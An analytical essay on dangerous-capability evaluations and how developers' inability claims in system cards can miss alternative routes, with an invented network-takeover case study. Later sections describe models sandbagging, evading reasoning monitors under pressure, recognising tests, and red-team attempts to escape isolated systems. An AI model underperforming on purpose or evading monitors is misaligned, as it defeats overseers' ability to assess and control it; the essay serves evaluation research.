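When a developer releases a new model, it usually publishes a *system card*, a report on the model's abilities and risks. It also checks the model against the thresholds in its own safety framework. If it concludes that the model has not reached a threshold, it is making an inability claim.

### How developers now rule out a threshold

Anthropic's CB-2 threshold covers help with developing new chemical or biological weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 fell short of "functionally replacing rare expert talent, which is the limiting factor in developing novel weapons". Three weeks later, it reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5, which had several of the weaknesses that had led to the Mythos 5.1 judgment. Anthropic wrote that these weaknesses "limit its ability to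 substitute for scarce human expertise".

Both judgments rest on the premise that every route requires rare expertise. But a group might recruit an expert, or have the model produce many proposals and check them with specialist software. Anthropic discusses neither possibility in its summaries of the judgments.

A later exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2 did allow for human expertise. The blogger Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Teams, at least one made up of experts, used the model to write reports on two scenarios. Graders scored the finished reports, so an expert could supply judgment the model lacked. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. This is better evidence of inability than a failed sub-skill test, because it covers several ways of combining the model with a person.

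But the participants seem to have had only about 16 hours, and a weapons program could take years. Teams also reported operational problems that Anthropic linked to its products and tools, so a better harness might have raised the scores. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2, but wants Anthropic to clarify what score would have met the threshold.

For AI research, Anthropic also measures the final outcome. It reported that Opus 5.5 was far from replacing its researchers and that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in its pace of development. The overall pace reflects every way AI speeds up the work, including ways nobody listed, but it is hard to measure. Mowshowitz cites a METR estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as 3. Although that estimate was for a stronger internal model than Mythos 5.2, Mowshowitz argues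 that Anthropic could not confidently say Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold.

OpenAI released two GPT-6.2 models in November 2026, Astra and the lighter Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as having concluded that Astra reaches the High level for AI self-improvement but Sol does not. OpenAI rated both models High in biology, below its Critical level. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate biology evaluations for High and Critical, so a model can pass the High evaluations without reaching the Critical level.

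SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an outside evaluation, found no "distinct step change in biological capabilities" from earlier models. Anthropic similarly wrote that Opus 5.5 "differed only modestly" from Mythos 5.1. Such comparisons save work, but if evaluators overlooked a route when they judged the older model, their judgment of the new one has the same gap.

OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical, its highest cybersecurity threshold, despite failures on the hardest tests. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that no model broke into a fully protected target in tests by the security firm Irregular, and that the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved.

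That fits Critical capability, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes as finding unknown flaws and developing new exploits across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A model can do this without being able to break into the best-protected systems. An evaluator who had required success on those 15 challenges would have wrongly concluded that the model was below the threshold.

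Google was more cautious about Gemini 4 Argon. According to Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, its safety assessment could not rule out that the model had reached several thresholds. Google has to rely on safeguards for those risks because it can't argue that the model lacks the ability. Mowshowitz also complains that the 217-page safety report gives many scores without a way to tell what they mean. Readers can't check an inability claim unless the developer explains which result would have refuted it.

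### What precursor tasks are good for

A developer can cheaply run an automated test of a sub-skill on every version of a model during training and, if the score rises, look more closely long before release. A laboratory trial like Hong and colleagues' is far too slow to repeat for every version. Evaluators also can't test a whole biological attack, so they have to test parts of one or use harmless substitutes.

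Some steps can't be bypassed. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the reasoning behind scheming. To scheme, a model has to realize that someone with opposing goals oversees it, then decide to play along for a while, evade the oversight or change the overseer's goals. A model that can't reason this way can't scheme, almost by definition, so a sound test of this reasoning could rule out scheming.

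Showing that a model cannot scheme would not rule out the same damage by another route. Balesni and colleagues point out that a malicious person could fine-tune a model to plant flaws in critical software, even if the model could never have come up with that plan itself. Several of them worked at Apollo Research, which later found that its precursor tasks predicted scheming poorly and advised testing the target capability directly where possible.

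An essay on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, argues that dangerous-capability tests should be much harder. When a model passes one of today's tests, critics can still object that a real attack would be more difficult. Developers then write a slightly harder test, and critics can raise the same objection. The essay warns that models could pass every available test before anyone has evidence strong enough to justify costly precautions.

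The proposed alternative is a trial in which untrained people try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Each participant gets $50,000, a basic laboratory and perhaps three months, and has to find the method and buy the equipment. Half have help from an AI model, and the rest have only the internet. An expert could step in if something became unsafe, and a trusted team could carry out the most dangerous steps separately, but these safeguards would leave part of the attack untested. Even if none of 50 participants with the model succeeded, the true success rate could be almost 6%.

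The essay also assumes that a model that fails these tests is probably safe, but one of its own examples gives reason to doubt this. FutureHouse, an AI-for-science organization, tested whether models could work out why a laboratory procedure had gone wrong. The models did much worse than PhD-level researchers. But the researchers could use tools and the models couldn't, so models with web search might have done much better.

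These arguments support using precursor tasks to justify running an expensive test sooner, but not to justify canceling one. Evaluators could run the full threat scenario on a fixed schedule, and earlier if a precursor score rises, rather than wait for every enabling capability to appear, as they would under Meta's framework.

### Seven steps toward a sounder claim

An evaluator who wants to allow for other routes can proceed as follows:

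1. State which model version, which actor and which harm the claim covers.
2. Draw the known routes to the harm, showing which steps must follow one another and which are alternatives.
3. Ask people outside the team to look for missing routes.
4. Give the agent the tools, access and number of attempts that the actor would have.
5. Test the whole task wherever this is safe and feasible.
6. Remove one component at a time to find out which ones the successes depend on.
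7. Report an upper bound on the success rate, and a date or event that ends the claim.

Balesni and colleagues describe most capability evaluations as a shorter version of this process. Evaluators draw a graph of capabilities and their connections, choose tasks to measure each capability, run the tasks, and combine the results into one probability. In practice, they usually leave the graph unstated. Balesni and colleagues list four assumptions behind this probability, and a bypass can make any of them fail.

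| Assumption | What has to be true | How a bypass can break it |
|---|---|---|
| The capabilities are complete | The graph includes every capability that could lead to the harm | Nobody thought of the route |
| The tasks are complete | The tests cover every capability, or failure on them predicts failure on the rest | The evaluators knew of the route but tested a different one |
| The tasks are relevant | Test results predict what the model would do in use | The test bans a tool that the actor would have |
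| Elicitation is sufficient | The evaluators got close to the model's best performance | The prompt or training steers the model away from its best route |

In a graph of this kind, two arrows leading to "enter the network" could mean that the attacker needs both skills or only one. Evaluators should mark which, because lacking one skill blocks the route only if both are required. Failed tests can rule out the harm only if every route includes at least one step the model can't get past.

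People who have worked on real attacks, or on defending against them, are more likely than the test's designers to notice a route the test leaves out. Evaluators could also have AI models look for routes on a practice network. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar practice, in which teams of the company's strongest models try to escape its isolated research systems or reach the internet.

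Evaluators can also state the list's completeness as a claim in the argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does this in its case about misaligned models, where one of eight numbered claims is "Threat modeling is sufficient". A critic who finds a serious route missing from the list then knows which claim it refutes.

### Finding the cause of each failure

Before treating a failed run as evidence that the model can't do a task, evaluators should read the run to find out what went wrong. Some failures have nothing to do with ability. The harness may have cut off the instructions, or the model may have refused the task or stopped with most of its budget unused. Evaluators should fix such problems and rerun the task, even during the final test. SecureBio avoided the problem of refusals by including a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards.

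Other failures have no obvious fix, such as when a model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. Evaluators should try to correct these on a separate set of practice tasks, with better tools, prompts or training. If the same mistakes still appear in the final test, evaluators can count them as failures. Tuning the agent on the final tasks would make the result harder to apply to new tasks.

The failures that matter most for bypasses are those with a fix that works on one task but might hurt performance on others. For example, an agent may do arithmetic in text when it should write code, or click through menus when a typed command would work better. Telling it to always use code could make it worse at other tasks. But an attacker with a single target can ignore those side effects and give whatever instruction works, so evaluators should allow task-specific instructions when they test that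 threat.

Fine-tuning can also hide a route from evaluators. In an example from Balesni and colleagues, evaluators train a model to solve hard physics problems only by deriving formulas. This makes the model less likely to write a simulation, even if that was its better method.

The agent also needs a large enough computing budget. If an expert would need ten hours at $100 an hour, a reasonable minimum is $2,000, twice the expert's cost, and it should be higher if the evaluation considers a well-funded attacker. A second team can then spend a week trying to raise the score. If it easily succeeds, the first team's score was too low to support an inability claim.

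Withholding a tool is a poor basis for an inability claim about a highly autonomous agent. Balesni and colleagues note that such an agent could acquire tools or access that nobody meant to give it.

### A failed reverse-engineering test, revised

In this invented example, evaluators want to know whether a model could help a criminal take over a company's network. Many of the companies at risk use the same remote-access software to let employees connect from home. The software's maker does not publish the source code. To find a new flaw in the software, an attacker would normally have to *reverse-engineer* it, or work out how it operates without seeing the source code.

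The evaluators therefore give the model 40 small programs and ask it to find the flaw in each. The model works in text, without tools, and finds none of the flaws. They report that the model cannot help a criminal break into these companies because it cannot reverse-engineer software.

The first step is to make the claim more specific. The revised version covers one programmer with no security training, who spends two days and up to $2,000 in computing on each company. Success means getting control of an administrator's account. The evaluators then draw the routes:

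```
Control of an administrator's account =
    a way in:
        a new flaw in the remote-access software
        OR a known flaw that the company has not fixed
        OR a leaked password
    AND
    a way from there to the administrator's account
```

Only the first way in depends on reverse engineering the software, so the original claim would have failed at this step even if the test had measured that skill perfectly. An outside security tester adds two more ways in, buying access from another criminal and tricking an employee into revealing a password.

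Next, the evaluators give the agent an interpreter, web access, a public collection of exploits and a *decompiler*, a program that turns compiled software into something closer to source code. With these tools, the agent solves 9 of the original 40 tasks, so the first test also underestimated the sub-skill.

For the end-to-end test, the evaluators build 100 practice networks, each with a mock company website and simulated leaks of the company's data. Ten hired programmers each attack ten networks with the agent's help over four working weeks. Each trial covers everything the criminal could do against one company, including repeated attempts, so they don't have to convert a success rate per attempt into one per company.

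| Practice networks | Number | Taken over |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated remote-access software | 30 | 12 |
| Up to date, with a leaked password | 5 | 2 |
| Up to date, with no leaked password | 65 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 14 |

The model helped take over 14 of the 100 networks, which contradicts the claim that it "cannot help a criminal break in." If the mix of networks resembles that of real companies, a criminal using the model to attack ten companies at random has about a 78% chance of taking over at least one network (1 − 0.86¹⁰ = 0.78).

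The evaluators then remove components and rerun the test on the 30 outdated networks. The programmers take over 11 networks without the decompiler, but only 1 without the public exploits. The decompiler makes little or no difference on these networks, while nearly all the successes depend on exploits that other people wrote.

To simulate an attacker who has bought access, the evaluators start the agent inside the 65 networks it couldn't enter. It reaches an administrator's account in 26 of them (40%). A criminal who can buy access therefore has a good chance even against a company with up-to-date software.

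The revised claim is much narrower than the original. For companies with up-to-date remote-access software, no leaked passwords and nobody selling access to their networks, 65 failures in 65 trials show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 4.5%. The claim covers only this model version, this actor and companies like the 65 in the test. It does not cover tricking employees, because the evaluators did not test that route.

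The developer can't use this result to argue that the model is safe to release without safeguards, because the model succeeded in 14 takeovers against companies with weaker protection and one route remains untested. The developer can still use the reverse-engineering test as an early warning for the 65 well-protected networks, where a takeover may require finding a new flaw. If the score with a decompiler rises well above 9 out of 40, the evaluators should repeat the full test.

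### When the claim should expire

A developer should withdraw the claim when it changes the model or when a much better harness appears. In the example, the evaluators would also have to withdraw it if someone published an exploit for the current remote-access software. Until the companies installed an update, the 65 networks would be as exposed as the 30 outdated ones, where the criminal succeeded 40% of the time.

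Even without such an event, a few months may be too long. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 and Mythos 5.2 about ten weeks later. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) quotes Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead as saying that the new version roughly doubled the older one's results in finding software flaws. Mozilla works closely with Anthropic, and the figures come from separate searches rather than a controlled comparison. Still, they suggest that a bound measured on one version could be badly out of date for the next.

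Results can change before release too. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with some safeguards turned off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them. This was a change in refusals rather than ability, but an inability claim should also name the exact version tested.

### Missing routes and deliberate failure

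Evaluators can't prove that their list of routes is complete. Balesni and colleagues recommend consulting a varied group of experts and updating the list regularly, but they say there is no agreed procedure for ensuring completeness.

Two teams working separately can roughly estimate how many routes they have both missed. Suppose one team finds 12 routes, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's routes, so it may have found about half of all the routes, which suggests a total of about 20. Together, the teams have listed 16, so about four are missing. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. The method assumes that all routes are equally easy to find, so the estimate would be too low if both teams tend to overlook unusual routes.

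A model may also fail on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. The full procedure doesn't solve this problem, because a model can deliberately fail an end-to-end test as well as a precursor task.

Balesni and colleagues describe three ways to argue that a model isn't sandbagging. Evaluators could show that the model can't sandbag, that they would notice if it did, or that they have prevented it from doing so. The first argument is circular if the test measures an ability that sandbagging requires.

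The second is becoming harder to make. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform in evaluations without being caught by systems that monitor its written reasoning. OpenAI was deliberately pushing the model to evade the monitors, so this does not show that it sandbags on its own. But once a model has shown that it can avoid detection, a monitor finding nothing is weaker evidence that the model isn't sandbagging.

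Newer models also seem better at recognizing tests. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion that it was being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, and OpenAI saw more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz describes much higher test awareness in Gemini 4 Argon, with mixed evidence about how it affects results. A model that recognizes a test does not necessarily underperform, but it would have to recognize tests to choose to fail only on them.

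To prevent sandbagging, evaluators can fine-tune a model on examples of the best possible performance and then test it on similar tasks. This requires examples at least as good as what the model could do if it tried, which may not exist for tasks where it could outperform people. It also assumes that the model can't resist the training. Balesni and colleagues suggest testing a series of comparable models of increasing size. If scores rise steadily and then drop for a larger model, evaluators should investigate, although real abilities can also change suddenly.

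Evaluators can test whether their methods would catch a hidden ability by training a model to hide one unless the prompt contains a password. They then give the model, without the password, to a team that doesn't know about the training. If the team reports that the model lacks the ability, its methods could miss the same kind of concealment in other models. If the team finds the ability, its methods can detect this trained behavior, but a model that hides an ability without being trained to might do so differently.
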